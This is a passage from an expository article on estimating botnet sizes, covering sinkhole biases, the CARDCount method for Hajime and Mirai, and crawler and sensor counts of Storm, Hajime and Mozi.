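Plohmann and colleagues warned that large figures bring attention and money, which fits the Conficker headlines well. ENISA added that botnet numbers influence hundreds of millions of euros of security spending. Nazario told Network Computing that marketing sometimes takes priority over science in botnet data, and that officials who quote sizes rely on researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell security products. Plohmann and colleagues also note that victims of flooding attacks may exaggerate an attacker's capacity so as not to look like easy targets.

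But incentives explain less of the other disputes. Two large antivirus companies produced the Flashback counts that were too low. A fall in infections could make companies that offered removal tools look good, but the tarpit explains Symantec's figure without that motive. The highest count for Eleven11bot came from a non-profit. Both errors were technical, and other researchers found them because they had observed the same botnet independently.

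### When a biased count is still useful

Someone who runs a sinkhole could accept all this and reply that the absolute number hardly matters. A bathroom scale that always shows two thirds of the true weight still shows whether a diet is working. If a count records a constant fraction or multiple of the real number, the error cancels when one count is divided by another:

recorded change = true change × (later bias ÷ earlier bias)

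Here "bias" means the recorded number divided by the true one. The same holds for a comparison between two networks, except that the brackets contain one network's bias divided by the other's. CircleID's *Botnet Metrics and Calibration* (2012) likens sinkholes to rain gauges. Internet providers see many botnets through DNS lookups, but each provider observes them slightly differently. The article proposes that each provider compare its figure for one botnet with a sinkhole's count and use the result to scale its figures for all the others.

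van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, relied on comparisons of this kind. AbuseHUB is a Dutch clearing house that passes data on infected machines to internet providers, and the government wanted to know whether it reduced infections. To limit address churn, van Eeten and colleagues counted addresses in 24-hour windows and averaged the daily counts. They accepted that this could grossly undercount the infected machines, and they used longer periods when they wanted absolute totals. They also warned that NAT and churn offset each other to different degrees in different networks.

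That warning can be tested on their 2014 Conficker figures. Per million broadband subscribers, the sinkholes recorded a daily average of 88 addresses in the Netherlands, 397 in Germany, 348 in Britain and 344 in France. With Torpig's ratios of addresses to machines, a ten-day count would have inflated Germany's infection rate relative to the Dutch rate almost eightfold. In a 24-hour count, though, a machine whose provider renews its address once a day appears under two addresses at most. Even if every German bot appeared twice and every Dutch one once, Germany would still have about 199 infections per million subscribers, more than double the Dutch rate but well below the British and French figures. The Netherlands would therefore still have the lowest rate after this correction, but the order of the other three countries could change.

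Changes over time also need a comparison. The Dutch daily average for Conficker fell 34%, from 609 addresses in 2014 to 400 in 2015. Italy's fell 33% and Britain's fell 47%. The Dutch fall alone is not evidence that AbuseHUB worked, because countries without it saw similar or larger falls.

The reply fails when the bias changes. Symantec's count of Flashback fell by 79% while the botnet hardly shrank, because the tarpit had cut the share of bots that reached Symantec's sinkhole. A provider that introduces carrier-grade NAT would also seem to have fewer infected customers, even if nobody had cleaned any machines. Blocklists are a bigger problem for evaluations like the one of AbuseHUB, because providers that fight botnets are probably also more likely to block the botnets' domain names. Their infected customers would disappear from the sinkhole's logs whether or not anyone had removed the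 malware.

van Eeten and colleagues guarded against some of these errors by checking whether a pattern appeared both in the daily averages and in the total number of addresses over a longer period. If a provider shortens its leases, the long-period total rises much more than the daily average, so the two disagree and reveal the change. Carrier-grade NAT and blocklists lower both, and this check would miss them. Data from several botnets help only partly, since all the sources in the evaluation counted addresses and a change in how a provider assigns them affects every one.

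The proposal to use one botnet's sinkhole to gauge the size of others also depends on different botnets infecting similar machines. Torpig's bots in corporate networks each used far fewer addresses than those on dial-up, cable or DSL lines. A correction derived from a botnet of home computers would therefore make a botnet of office computers look several times smaller than it was, even within the same country.

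## Hajime and Mirai: correcting address counts for reassignment

Torpig and Flashback bots sent an identifier that stayed the same when their IP address changed. For most botnets, observers see only IP addresses, and Torpig's ratio of addresses to machines varied too much between networks for a single correction to work. In 2023, Böck and colleagues published a method that corrects each network separately, using data on how long its provider leaves an address with the same customer. They tested it on a known number of devices, then applied it to the botnets Hajime and Mirai.

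Hajime and Mirai both consist of routers, cameras and other connected devices. Mirai became famous in 2016 for some of the largest flooding attacks recorded until then. Hajime targets many of the same devices, but Herwig, Harvey and colleagues found in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* that it had only spread and had not attacked anyone.

Bots in both networks have identifiers, but these change whenever the device restarts. Hajime bots also generate a new one after some software updates. Herwig and colleagues collected 10.5 million Hajime identifiers in four months, although they never saw more than about 96,000 bots in any 20-minute period. They saw 5.4 million addresses over the same four months, so counting identifiers would probably have overestimated the botnet's size even more than counting addresses.

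### BinCount and MaxCount

Böck and colleagues compared their method with two older ones. One of them, BinCount, counts the distinct addresses that appear in a time window. Eleven of the 14 papers they reviewed used only BinCount, and the most common window was 24 hours.

MaxCount is the largest number of addresses active at the same moment. An address counts as active at a moment if it sent messages before and after that moment, with no gap longer than a chosen limit. Since a machine normally has one public address at a time, address churn hardly inflates the count.

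Yan, Ying and colleagues refined MaxCount in 2014 by finding the maximum for each autonomous system (AS) and adding them up. Suppose a botnet has 600 active addresses in a German network and 300 in a Brazilian one during the German evening, then 200 and 500 during the Brazilian evening. MaxCount is 900, the higher of the two totals. The per-AS version adds the German peak of 600 to the Brazilian peak of 500, for a total of 1,100.

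### How CARDCount works

The new method, CARDCount (short for "Considering Address Reassignment Duration when Counting"), estimates how many addresses one machine would use during the observation period, then divides the number of recorded addresses by that estimate.

Suppose a provider assigns every address for exactly one day, and the observation lasts seven days. An assignment overlaps the observation if it begins at any time from one day before the start until the end, a span of eight days. Those that begin in the first or last day of this span overlap by half a day on average, and those that begin in the six days between overlap by a full day. The average overlap is therefore (½ + 6 + ½) ÷ 8, or 7/8 of a day. For an assignment of duration d and an observation of length T, the general result is:

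average overlap = d × T ÷ (d + T)

A machine that is online throughout fills the whole observation with such pieces, so it appears under T divided by the average overlap, which is 1 + T/d addresses. In the example this makes eight addresses in seven days, because the observation normally begins and ends in the middle of an assignment. The number of machines is then:

machines = addresses × d ÷ (d + T)

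If 800 addresses from this provider appear during the week, they correspond to 800 × 1/8 = 100 machines.

Durations vary within real providers. For each AS, CARDCount therefore calculates d ÷ (d + T) for every duration in a sample, multiplies the average by the number of addresses recorded there, and then adds up the results for all ASes. In their slides, Böck and colleagues calculate that seven Deutsche Telekom addresses in a week correspond to 1.59 machines. If the provider always reassigned addresses daily, the result would be only 0.875.

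The simple version of the formula is already fairly accurate for Torpig. If addresses throughout Germany were reassigned daily, the 325,816 German addresses from the ten-day takeover would correspond to about 29,600 machines. Counting by machine identifier gave 24,413.

But the averaging step seems to make CARDCount's estimates too low where durations vary. If a provider's customers alternate between one-day and 13-day assignments, each customer changes address twice in 14 days, so in a seven-day observation the average machine changes once and shows two addresses. 200 addresses therefore correspond to 100 machines, but CARDCount averages 1/8 and 13/20 and estimates 77.5. The estimate is too low because the formula gives every duration in the sample equal weight, although a long assignment is more likely to overlap the observation than a short one.

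### Where the durations come from

Providers rarely publish their reassignment policies, so Böck and colleagues used data from RIPE Atlas, a network of small devices, called probes, that volunteers connect to their networks. More than 10,000 probes were in place in 2018. Every hour, each probe contacts a server that returns the public address the request came from. The probe reports this address with its permanent identifier, so researchers can track a device as its address changes. Böck and colleagues excluded probes outside homes, probes with more than one internet connection and a few other unusual cases.

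An earlier study based on the same probes, summarised by RIPE Labs, shows why the correction has to be made separately for each network. The French provider Orange usually changed a customer's address after a week, and after even the shortest outage. The study found no North American provider that changed addresses on a regular schedule, and addresses there typically lasted for weeks. One large European provider told the researchers that it changes addresses every 24 hours to protect its customers' privacy. That provider does not use DHCP and keeps no record of earlier assignments, so almost any disconnection leads to a new address.

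### A test on devices of known number

The probes also provided a test, because their permanent identifiers give the true number of devices. Böck and colleagues took about 1,800 probes in 39 ASes and estimated how many there were from their addresses alone. The table gives each estimate divided by the true number, so 1.00 is a perfect result.

| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
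| BinCount | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 |
| MaxCount | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MaxCount per AS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

BinCount is useless over a month, while the per-AS version of MaxCount is almost perfect, as expected, because volunteers leave their probes switched on and nearly all the probes are online together at some point. CARDCount came out slightly lower than MaxCount, even though it had the advantage of using durations from the same kind of probes in the same year. Böck and colleagues attribute the shortfall to probes that were offline for part of the period and so used fewer addresses than expected. The averaging problem may also have contributed.

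Botnet observers see their population much less completely. To imitate this, Böck and colleagues divided the data into hours and kept each probe in each hour with a probability of 80%, 50% or 30%. These are the results for a one-day window:

| Method | 80% per hour | 50% per hour | 30% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinCount | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| MaxCount | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| MaxCount per AS | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
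| CARDCount | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Missed observations hardly affect CARDCount because it needs only one observation of each address. If the chance of observing an address is 30% an hour, the chance of observing it at least once is 76% if it lasts four hours and 99.98% if it lasts a day. MaxCount, by contrast, needs observations of many addresses at the same time.

This comparison probably understates how well MaxCount would work in practice. Its result of 0.32 at 30% coverage means that it treated a probe as absent in almost every hour that the simulation hid it. For Hajime, Böck and colleagues considered an address inactive only after a gap of more than ten observation intervals. Under the same rule, which here would allow gaps of up to ten hours, a probe with a stable address would have counted as active about 89% of the time.

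Böck and colleagues also treat the simulation as a test of member churn, meaning bots joining and leaving. But the simulation hides probes at random hours, so a probe missing at three o'clock may well be back at four, and it belongs to the population all day. The simulation does not cover bots that are infected for a few hours and never return.

Böck and colleagues also tested CARDCount with deliberately wrong durations. Shifting each duration by two hours changed the totals very little. Adding 24 hours or subtracting 12 pushed the estimates outside the method's own margin of error, but Böck and colleagues still judged CARDCount highly accurate even with large deviations.

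That judgement holds for a total over many networks, because some of them leave addresses in place for months and a day more or less does not matter. It does not hold for a provider that reassigns addresses daily. In the example with 800 addresses, using a duration of two days instead of one would raise the estimate from 100 machines to 178, and using 12 hours would lower it to 53.

### The estimates for Hajime and Mirai

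For Hajime, Böck and colleagues used 28 days of crawls, from 22 February to 21 March 2018, that Herwig and colleagues had run every 16 minutes. Böck and colleagues believed the botnet received no updates in that time, but Herwig and colleagues recorded several from 18 March onward. An update gives some bots new identifiers without changing their addresses, so these updates should have had little effect on the address counts.

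A network telescope of about 65,000 unused addresses collected the Mirai data in February 2018. It recorded the bots as they searched for new victims, much as Arbor's monitoring had recorded Blaster.

The table below includes only ASes with at least 20 probes (36 ASes for Hajime and 38 for Mirai). The one-day and seven-day figures are averages over all windows of that length.

| Botnet | Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |
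|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime | BinCount | 4,592 | 11,290 | 33,496 |
| Hajime | MaxCount per AS | 3,096 | 3,351 | 3,521 |
| Hajime | CARDCount | 4,108 | 5,930 | 7,269 |
| Mirai | BinCount | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
| Mirai | MaxCount per AS | 1,837 | 2,187 | 2,673 |
| Mirai | CARDCount | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |

Over 28 days, CARDCount attributes 4.6 addresses to each Hajime device and 4.3 to each Mirai device. According to the paper's summary, CARDCount is 51.6% more accurate than the best earlier technique for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. Nobody knows the true sizes, so these percentages are instead the amounts by which the per-AS MaxCount falls short of CARDCount. For Hajime, for instance, MaxCount's 3,521 is 51.6% less than CARDCount's 7,269.

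The calculation assumes that CARDCount's figure is correct, so it cannot show that CARDCount is more accurate. A method that doubled every MaxCount would also be "50% more accurate" by this calculation. The paper also gives a different formula for these percentages, which divides the difference by the average of the two estimates. That formula would have given 69% for Hajime and 106% for Mirai.

The argument for CARDCount on real botnets is therefore indirect. It did well on the probes, and it should do equally well on bots if they change addresses about as often as the probes do. Böck and colleagues checked this using the bots' temporary identifiers. If a bot appears at addresses A, B and C in turn, it held B for at least the time between its first and last sightings there, and at most the time between its last sighting at A and its first at C. They discarded cases where these limits differed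 by more than 12 hours.

Enough data remained for seven ASes with Hajime bots and six with Mirai bots. The bots' address durations differed from the probes' by an average of 8.6 hours for Hajime and 16 hours for Mirai, and the bots' durations tended to be shorter. Böck and colleagues suspect that part of this comes from the check itself, because few bots stay infected long enough to show three addresses if each lasts a week.

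If the difference is real, it could matter in some networks. If the probes' addresses last 24 hours and the bots' addresses last 8.6 hours less, CARDCount's 28-day estimate would be 54% too high, compared with only 4% where addresses last a week. A real difference is plausible because many Hajime bots are routers. When such a router restarts, its household goes offline, and a provider like Orange gives it a new address when it reconnects.

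### The margin of error

Böck and colleagues present CARDCount as the first method of its kind to offer confidence intervals. For each AS, they give the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ ÷ √A, where σ is the standard deviation of the address durations and A is the number of addresses.

The units in this formula do not match, because it adds a standard deviation of durations, measured in hours, to a number of machines. The formula also makes the interval narrower as the number of addresses grows. More data makes an estimate of the average duration more precise, but the absolute error in a total grows as more uncertain contributions are added.

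A consistent version starts from the fact that each address contributes d ÷ (d + T) machines to the total. If σ′ is the standard deviation of that fraction, the interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × σ′ × √A

With 800 addresses and a σ′ of 0.1, an estimate of 100 machines would have a margin of about 5.5 machines either way. The mistake may be only in the printed formula. For ASes with 30 addresses or fewer, Böck and colleagues describe a different procedure that does not have this problem. They draw a random set of durations 1,000 times, recalculate the estimate each time and look at the spread of the results.

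Even a correct interval of this kind would account only for chance variation in how long addresses last, not for errors from wrong duration data, member churn or shared addresses. In the one-day simulations with 80% and 50% coverage, the true number of probes already lay outside CARDCount's interval.

### Machines that join and leave

Member churn is the most serious weakness of CARDCount because it affects what the result means. The formula assumes that each machine is present and using up addresses for the whole observation. Böck and colleagues give the example of seven bots that are each infected for a single day of one week and never change address. The observer records seven addresses, but CARDCount estimates about one machine.

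The size of this error follows from the earlier formula footprint = L × (1 + T/s), where L is the live population and s the average stay. Every member starts with one address, and the L members online at any moment also change address at a rate of one per duration d. Assuming that no two bots ever use the same address, the observer records:

addresses = L × (1 + T/s + T/d)

The table applies this to two invented networks, each with 1,000 live bots that stay infected for five days on average. The observation lasts 28 days, and the networks differ only in how long a bot keeps the same address.

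| Address lasts | Live population | Footprint | BinCount | CARDCount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 6,600 | 34,600 | 1,193 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 6,600 | 6,880 | 5,375 |

In the first network, CARDCount's estimate is close to the live population but misses more than 80% of the footprint. In the second, its estimate covers most of the footprint, but a simple address count would be more accurate. The same infection would seem four and a half times as large in one network as in the other, which is the kind of distortion a per-network correction is supposed to remove.

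Short-lived AI agents would cause the same difficulty. An agent that runs for only ten minutes will rarely change its address, so correcting for reassignment would reduce a count that was already about right.

Hajime and Mirai clearly had high member turnover. When the window grew from one day to 28 days, CARDCount's estimate rose by 77% for Hajime and nearly tripled for Mirai. Böck and colleagues attribute this to new infections replacing old ones, and they cite research in which most Mirai bots survived only a few hours. Herwig and colleagues found that Hajime's identifiers had a median lifetime of 5.6 hours in one stable period and 6.9 hours in another. The devices probably stayed in the botnet longer, since a device that restarts and is reinfected appears with a new identifier.

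The counts of 7,269 Hajime devices and 8,654 Mirai devices are therefore probably higher than the number online at once and lower than the number infected during the month. The MaxCount figures of 3,521 and 2,673 may also be valid, because they estimate the live population, or more exactly the sum of each network's peak, which doesn't necessarily grow with longer observation.

Böck and colleagues regard CARDCount as a lower bound because nearly all its known errors make the result too small. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the footprint and the durations are not too long. They also advise researchers who are unsure about member churn to publish BinCount, per-AS MaxCount and CARDCount together. In the two invented networks, readers could at least tell from a large gap between CARDCount and MaxCount that members were coming and going.

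### Networks without duration data

The corrected figures cover only a small share of each botnet's addresses. Hajime appeared under 2,254,532 addresses in 2,412 ASes over the 28 days, and 1.5% of those addresses belonged to an AS with enough probes. For Mirai, the share was 3.9% of 1,052,552 addresses.

The corrected ratio may not fit the remaining addresses. Most of the ASes with enough probes belong to home internet providers in Europe and North America, while more than half of all Hajime identifiers came from Brazil. In the Torpig case, a ratio from one country could fit another very badly. Applying the ratio anyway would give Hajime about 489,000 devices. For ASes without duration data, Böck and colleagues recommend the per-AS MaxCount. A total for the whole botnet would then add live populations in most networks to something closer to a footprint in others.

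RIPE Atlas has grown since 2018, and by 2022 it had 91 probes in Brazil and 73 in China. With a minimum of 20 probes per AS, 91 probes could cover at most four Brazilian networks, and they are probably spread over many more. But nearly 40% of the Hajime identifiers came from one Brazilian company, Telefônica Brasil, which uses three ASes, so 60 probes, with 20 in each of those ASes, could make a large difference.

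Mirai itself is another source of data on how long devices keep an address. In *Quantifying autonomous system ip churn using attack traffic of botnets*, Griffioen uses a weakness in how the malware generates random numbers to recognise the same infection after its address has changed. This makes it possible to measure address changes in any network with infected devices. According to Böck and colleagues, this research observed Mirai in 12,112 ASes, compared with 39 in their own test. Researchers could use durations from one botnet to correct the address counts of another, although infected devices that crash or restart often may change address more frequently than healthy ones.

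### Shared addresses

CARDCount cannot detect several bots behind one address, so like BinCount and MaxCount, it counts them as one. To see how common this was, Böck and colleagues looked for addresses where one identifier appeared, then a second, and then the first again. A restarted device would not go back to its old identifier, so this pattern indicates at least two bots at the same time. They found it at 214,686 Hajime addresses, or 9.5% of the total, in two thirds of the ASes. For Mirai, 77% of the ASes had such cases.

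An address with two bots and an address with 50 each count once in these shares, so the shares cannot be used to work out how many machines the count missed. Herwig and colleagues instead calculated the number of Hajime identifiers per address. Over ten days in which no update changed the bots' identifiers, this ratio was 0.75 in Brazil, 3.68 in China and 20 in South Korea. They attribute the Chinese figure to carrier-grade NAT. But a camera that restarts every day and keeps its address would also produce about ten identifiers in ten days, so the ratio cannot be used to correct address counts.

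Sharing and reassignment also make each other worse. If an observer can tell apart three bots behind one home router, each new address may add another three to the count. With carrier-grade NAT, a bot's public address may change from one connection to the next, which a model that assumes day-long assignments cannot describe.

Böck and colleagues dealt with this in the Mirai data by removing the affected networks. Whenever an infection appeared under at least three addresses for less than ten minutes each, they deleted the blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses involved. This reduced the number of addresses from 40,609 to 37,389. The deletion prevented carrier-grade NAT from inflating the estimate, but it also excluded the bots in those blocks.

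An internet provider could avoid much of this guesswork in its own network because it knows which customer had which address and when, but it still could not see how many devices in a household are infected. *On IP-Based Botnet Measurements* (Böck, 2024) concludes that the European Union's data protection regulation applies to botnet tracking, since IP addresses commonly count as personal data. Under these rules, researchers working in the public interest have the most freedom, while providers, who have the best data, face the tightest restrictions on what they may collect and how.

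## Storm and Hajime: crawling peer-to-peer botnets

The address counts for Hajime came from crawls, in which researchers ask bots for the addresses of other bots. Hajime is a peer-to-peer botnet, meaning that its members (peers) pass information directly to each other. It has no command server whose domain name a defender could take over. The best-studied early peer-to-peer botnet is Storm, which began spreading at the end of 2006 through e-mails that often posed as greeting cards. It sent spam from the computers it infected. *RatBot* (Yan, Chen and Eidenbenz, 2010) lists estimates of Storm's size from under 40,000 machines to 50 million.

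### Orders without a command server

*The Case for a Collaborative Universal Peer-to-Peer Botnet Investigation Framework* (Scanlon and Kechadi, 2014) explains that a new member of any peer-to-peer network must be able to reach at least one active member, so botnet malware often carries a list of addresses to try. Each member then keeps its own list of some of the others, and nobody has the complete list.

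Storm used a distributed hash table (DHT), a database that its members stored jointly. Each member had a 128-bit ID, and each entry had a 128-bit key. Members whose IDs were close to the key stored the entry. To measure closeness, the software compared two numbers bit by bit, wrote 1 where they differed and 0 where they agreed, and read the result as a binary number, the distance between them. With four-bit numbers, the distance from 1011 to 0111 is 1100, or 12, while the distance from 1011 to 1010 is 0001, or 1.

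To find an entry, a computer contacts the members it knows whose IDs are nearest the entry's key and asks them for members that are nearer still. It repeats this until it gets no closer. Each member knows many others with IDs near its own and only a few with distant IDs, which is enough for a search to reach any part of the network in a few steps.

Holz, Steiner and colleagues worked out how Storm's operators used this database in place of a command server (*Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, 2008). Each bot searched for a key that it calculated from the date and a random number from 0 to 31, so there were 32 possible keys a day. The operators knew the keys in advance and published under them the information a bot needed to find a control computer, which sent the orders. The keys served as rendezvous points that, unlike domain names, no registrar could suspend.

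### How a crawler lists the peers

A crawler sends the same lookup requests as a bot. It starts with the addresses in the malware's list, requests more from each of those peers, and continues until no new ones appear. Suppose peer A lists B and C, both of them list D, and D lists only A. A crawler that starts at A will find all four. If a fifth peer, E, lists A but is on no other peer's list, the crawler will never find it.

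Holz and colleagues' crawler sent 16 requests to every peer, each for an ID in a different part of that peer's contact list, to keep the replies from overlapping. It covered the whole network in 20 to 40 seconds. Bots come and go during a crawl, so a slow crawl would include bots that were never online at the same time.

A crawl produces a list of contacts that other computers have stored, many of which may be out of date. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues found in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* that Storm never deleted dead contacts. At one moment in February 2008, their crawler was tracking 290,262 peers, but only 38,630 (13%) behaved like active bots. The crawler had removed 75% of the 290,262 within the previous two hours, mostly because they did not answer or the network returned error messages.

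### Sensors and the bots a crawler cannot reach

A peer may also fail to answer because it is behind NAT. A NAT router normally blocks incoming traffic unless the machine behind it has recently sent something to the same outside address. A crawler's first request to such a bot is therefore lost. A sensor avoids this problem by joining the network as an ordinary-looking peer, answering lookups correctly and recording every bot that contacts it.

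In *Towards Complete Node Enumeration in a Peer-to-Peer Botnet*, Kang, Chan-Tin and colleagues ran 256 sensors in Storm in August and September 2008, and also ran a crawler for part of that time. Whenever a bot contacted a sensor, they sent back two queries, one from the sensor and one from an address the bot had never contacted. A bot behind NAT can receive only the sensor's query. About 6% of the addresses never answered the sensors, while 46% never answered the unfamiliar address. The difference suggests that a crawler could not have reached about 40% of the bots.

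The sensors found more addresses than the crawler every day, but they also missed some. Over eight days they recorded 87% of the addresses that the crawler found. The ones they missed had answered the crawler for an average of 19 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for those that both methods found. A bot that is online only briefly may never happen to contact a sensor. If each peer that a bot contacts has a probability p of being a sensor, and the bot contacts k peers, then:

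chance of recording the bot = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Kang and colleagues measured p at between 2.3% and 3.3%, depending on the kind of message. Even if p were 2%, the sensors would record 98% of bots that contact 200 peers and 87% of those that contact 100, but only 33% of those that contact 20.

Later botnets were even harder to crawl. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues used crawlers and sensors on the peer-to-peer botnets active in 2012 and found that crawling could underestimate a botnet's size by a factor of about 100. Between 60% and 87% of the peers they listed were behind NAT, proxies or firewalls. If a crawler missed all of these peers but no others, its count would be too low by a factor of at most eight. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from bots that are on no other bot's list, like E in the example.

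### Two sets of figures for Storm

Storm first used Overnet, an existing file-sharing network that still had ordinary users. In October 2007, newer versions moved to a separate network with encrypted messages, which Holz and colleagues call Stormnet. The table shows Holz and colleagues' figures for both networks, followed by three from Kanich and colleagues.

| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
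| Addresses in Overnet during October 2007 | 1,777,886 |
| Peers online at once in Overnet, including file sharers | 45,000–80,000 |
| Peers publishing Storm's entries in Overnet, per day | 5,000–6,000 |
| Peers online at once in Stormnet, December 2007 to February 2008 | 5,000–40,000 |
| IDs on a typical day in 2008 | over 900,000 |
| Addresses on a typical day in 2008 | over 300,000 |
| Active bots in 2008 | under 40,000 |

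Holz and colleagues gave only upper and lower bounds for the number of Storm bots in Overnet. The upper bound counted all peers online, and the lower bound counted the peers that published Storm's characteristic entries. The lower bound must be far below the true number, because bots without a public address did not publish in Overnet.

Kanich and colleagues write that naive methods overestimate the number of active bots by an order of magnitude, but they compare the bots live at one moment (under 40,000) with the IDs (900,000) and addresses (300,000) accumulated over a whole day. Torpig had 2.3 to 2.7 times as many machines in a day as at any one moment. If Storm was similar, about 100,000 machines took part each day, and the address count was about three times the number of machines.

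Dark Reading's *The World's Biggest Botnets* reports that the security company Damballa put Storm at 230,000 active members per 24 hours. That figure is closer to Kanich and colleagues' daily count of addresses than to any plausible number of machines in early 2008, although Storm's size changed over time.

### File sharers mistaken for bots

In Overnet, a crawler had to distinguish bots from people sharing music and films. Kanich and colleagues tried two rules. The first counted any peer that published or searched for files with descriptive labels as a file sharer, because nearly all versions of Storm left these labels out, and counted every other peer as a bot. The second counted a peer as a bot only if it used a key known to belong to Storm.

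They later found a way to test these rules on all the peers seen in one 24-hour period. About 35% of the peers were bots. The first rule classified 94% as bots, and the second classified only one peer as a bot. When a crawler sees little of what each peer does, a rule that treats peers as bots until something rules them out will overcount, and a rule that requires positive proof will undercount.

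The test relied on a flaw in Storm. Each bot was supposed to choose a random 128-bit ID, and it generated the bytes one after another with this formula, where "mod" means the remainder after division:

next value = ((1,664,525 × current value + 1,013,904,223) mod 2^32) mod 32,767

This is a widely published random number generator except for the last step, which limits it to 32,767 possible values. Each value determines the next, so the first one fixes the whole ID, and Storm could produce only 32,767 different IDs. A peer with any other ID was not a Storm bot, so at least 96% of the 900,000 IDs seen in a day must have come from something else.

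The same flaw made IDs useless for counting the real bots. If 38,630 bots each drew one of the 32,767 IDs with equal probability, they would have only about 22,700 different IDs between them.

It also casts doubt on Holz and colleagues' maximum for Overnet. They discarded any ID that appeared at several addresses, which would have been sensible if each bot had its own ID. But with 20,000 Storm bots online, about 46% would have shared an ID with another bot, and the filter could have removed them. Their maximum of 45,000 to 80,000 may therefore be too low.

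### Researchers and planted peers

Kanich and colleagues found that some peers in Stormnet were not bots. Other people had also worked out the encryption, and some of them were running crawlers or trying to disrupt the botnet. Holz and colleagues had assumed that only infected machines used Stormnet, and that they therefore no longer had to separate bots from other peers.

On 4 April 2008 Kanich and colleagues identified outside parties at seven locations in Europe, Iran and the United States. One on the American East Coast used 257 IDs from a single address. Another, in Germany, flooded the network with thousands of false addresses. Storm bots did not check whether a new contact existed before adding it to their lists, so the false addresses spread to other bots and to anyone crawling them.

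Forged sender addresses had a similar effect. At 14:00 on 10 March 2008, about 5,000 new hosts seemed to contact Kanich and colleagues' crawler. None answered its queries, and it soon dropped them. Counting every sender as a bot would have shown a sharp rise in infections.

The two research groups polluted the network too. Kanich and colleagues' crawler used a new random ID for every message, so over time it looked like millions of bots. Holz and colleagues added 2^24 (almost 17 million) false peers to see what the bots were searching for. They also noticed peers from other researchers' experiments, including some at the University of California, San Diego, where Kanich and colleagues worked, and removed them from their data.

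Kanich and colleagues filtered their own count by behaviour. To be counted, a peer had to answer several kinds of message. They removed a peer if it announced new peers much faster than a real bot could learn of them, or if too many of the addresses it passed on could not exist on the public internet. The resulting count was close to the number of active peers with valid Storm IDs, which is good evidence that the filter worked. But the ID check would not catch copies of the real malware run in a laboratory, because those also have valid IDs.

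Their crawler also missed bots behind NAT, so they made two changes on 28 January 2008. The crawler began answering the bots' own queries, which kept the NAT routers from closing the connection. It also took IDs close to then-popular keys so that more bots would contact it first, as they would a sensor. The number of active bots it recorded rose from 22,833 the day before to 37,472 the day after. Holz and colleagues' range for Stormnet from early January was 15,000 to 30,000, which includes the first figure but not the second, so their crawler may have missed many of the same bots.

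### Hajime's ten million keys

Hajime also uses a public network, the DHT of the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Herwig and colleagues could still distinguish its bots from ordinary users because Hajime bots download software from each other through their own protocol, which begins with an exchange of public encryption keys. The researchers started this exchange with every suspected bot, closed the connection once they had its key, and counted only peers that had supplied one.

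Herwig and colleagues found the bots through Hajime's system for distributing updates. A bot that has a file announces this in the DHT under a database key calculated from the file's name and the date. The researchers calculated the same keys and asked the peers that stored the announcements for the full list. These peers delete an announcement after 32 minutes, so the researchers repeated this every 16 minutes, from 26 January to the end of May 2018. They also looked up the keys for two days before and after the current date, to find bots with wrong clocks.

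When a list was long, each reply contained only a random part of it. The researchers therefore kept asking until replies with nothing new outnumbered the others three to one. They checked this rule against a standard result in probability, the coupon collector's problem. If someone draws at random from n different items and puts each one back, the average number of draws needed to see all of them is approximately:

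n × (ln n + 0.58)

For 1,000 bots, the formula gives about 7,500 draws. In the cases they checked, Herwig and colleagues had received at least as many addresses as the formula requires.

They also ran sensors, which announced that they had the files and recorded the addresses that requested them. The sensors recorded almost 3 million addresses, but the crawl had missed only 110,630 of these, or 2% of all addresses in the study. Sensors added much less than they had for Storm, probably because Hajime's bots announce themselves and a crawler can read the announcements without reaching the bots.

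About 40,000 Hajime bots were online in any 20-minute period during the first two months, but the keys collected over all four months totaled 10,536,174. The total grew so large because a Hajime bot exists only in the device's memory. Restarting the device removes the bot, and if the device is reinfected, the new copy generates a new key. Counting keys can therefore count the same device more than once, as counting IP addresses does when a device's address changes.

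The total corresponds to about 83,600 new keys a day. A fixed group of 40,000 devices, each restarting and being reinfected about twice a day, would have produced the same number, and so would 10.5 million devices that were each infected once. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the keys alone. AI agents that receive a new session identifier at every start would cause the same problem.

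Comparing the number of keys that appear with the number that disappear helps distinguish growth in the botnet from bots changing their keys. On 19 March 2018, an update made many bots generate new keys, so both numbers jumped although the botnet had hardly changed. On 25 March, after Hajime began exploiting a new flaw, only the number appearing jumped. The average number of bots online rose from 42,674 in the last hour of 24 March to 71,026 in the next hour, so this was real growth.

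Herwig and colleagues could not confirm that restarts caused most of the ordinary turnover. They cite research that found home routers restarted about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If restarts were the main cause, keys should have lasted longer in the United States than in India or Brazil, but they generally lasted for less time.

### Eight months of Hajime and Mozi

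A later study, *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023), supports the restart explanation with different evidence. It draws on crawls of Hajime and a similar botnet, Mozi, from July 2022 to February 2023. Mozi also infects routers, cameras and video recorders and uses BitTorrent's DHT. Unlike Hajime, it survives a restart, but it generates a new ID each time.

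| | Hajime | Mozi |
|---|---|---|
| IDs in eight months | 2,127,232 | 2,558,652 |
| Addresses in eight months | 881,616 | 919,518 |
| Per-AS MaxCount, daily average | 14,303 | 17,125 |
| IDs per day | 22,249 | 25,774 |
| IDs first seen that day | 9,822 | 12,141 |

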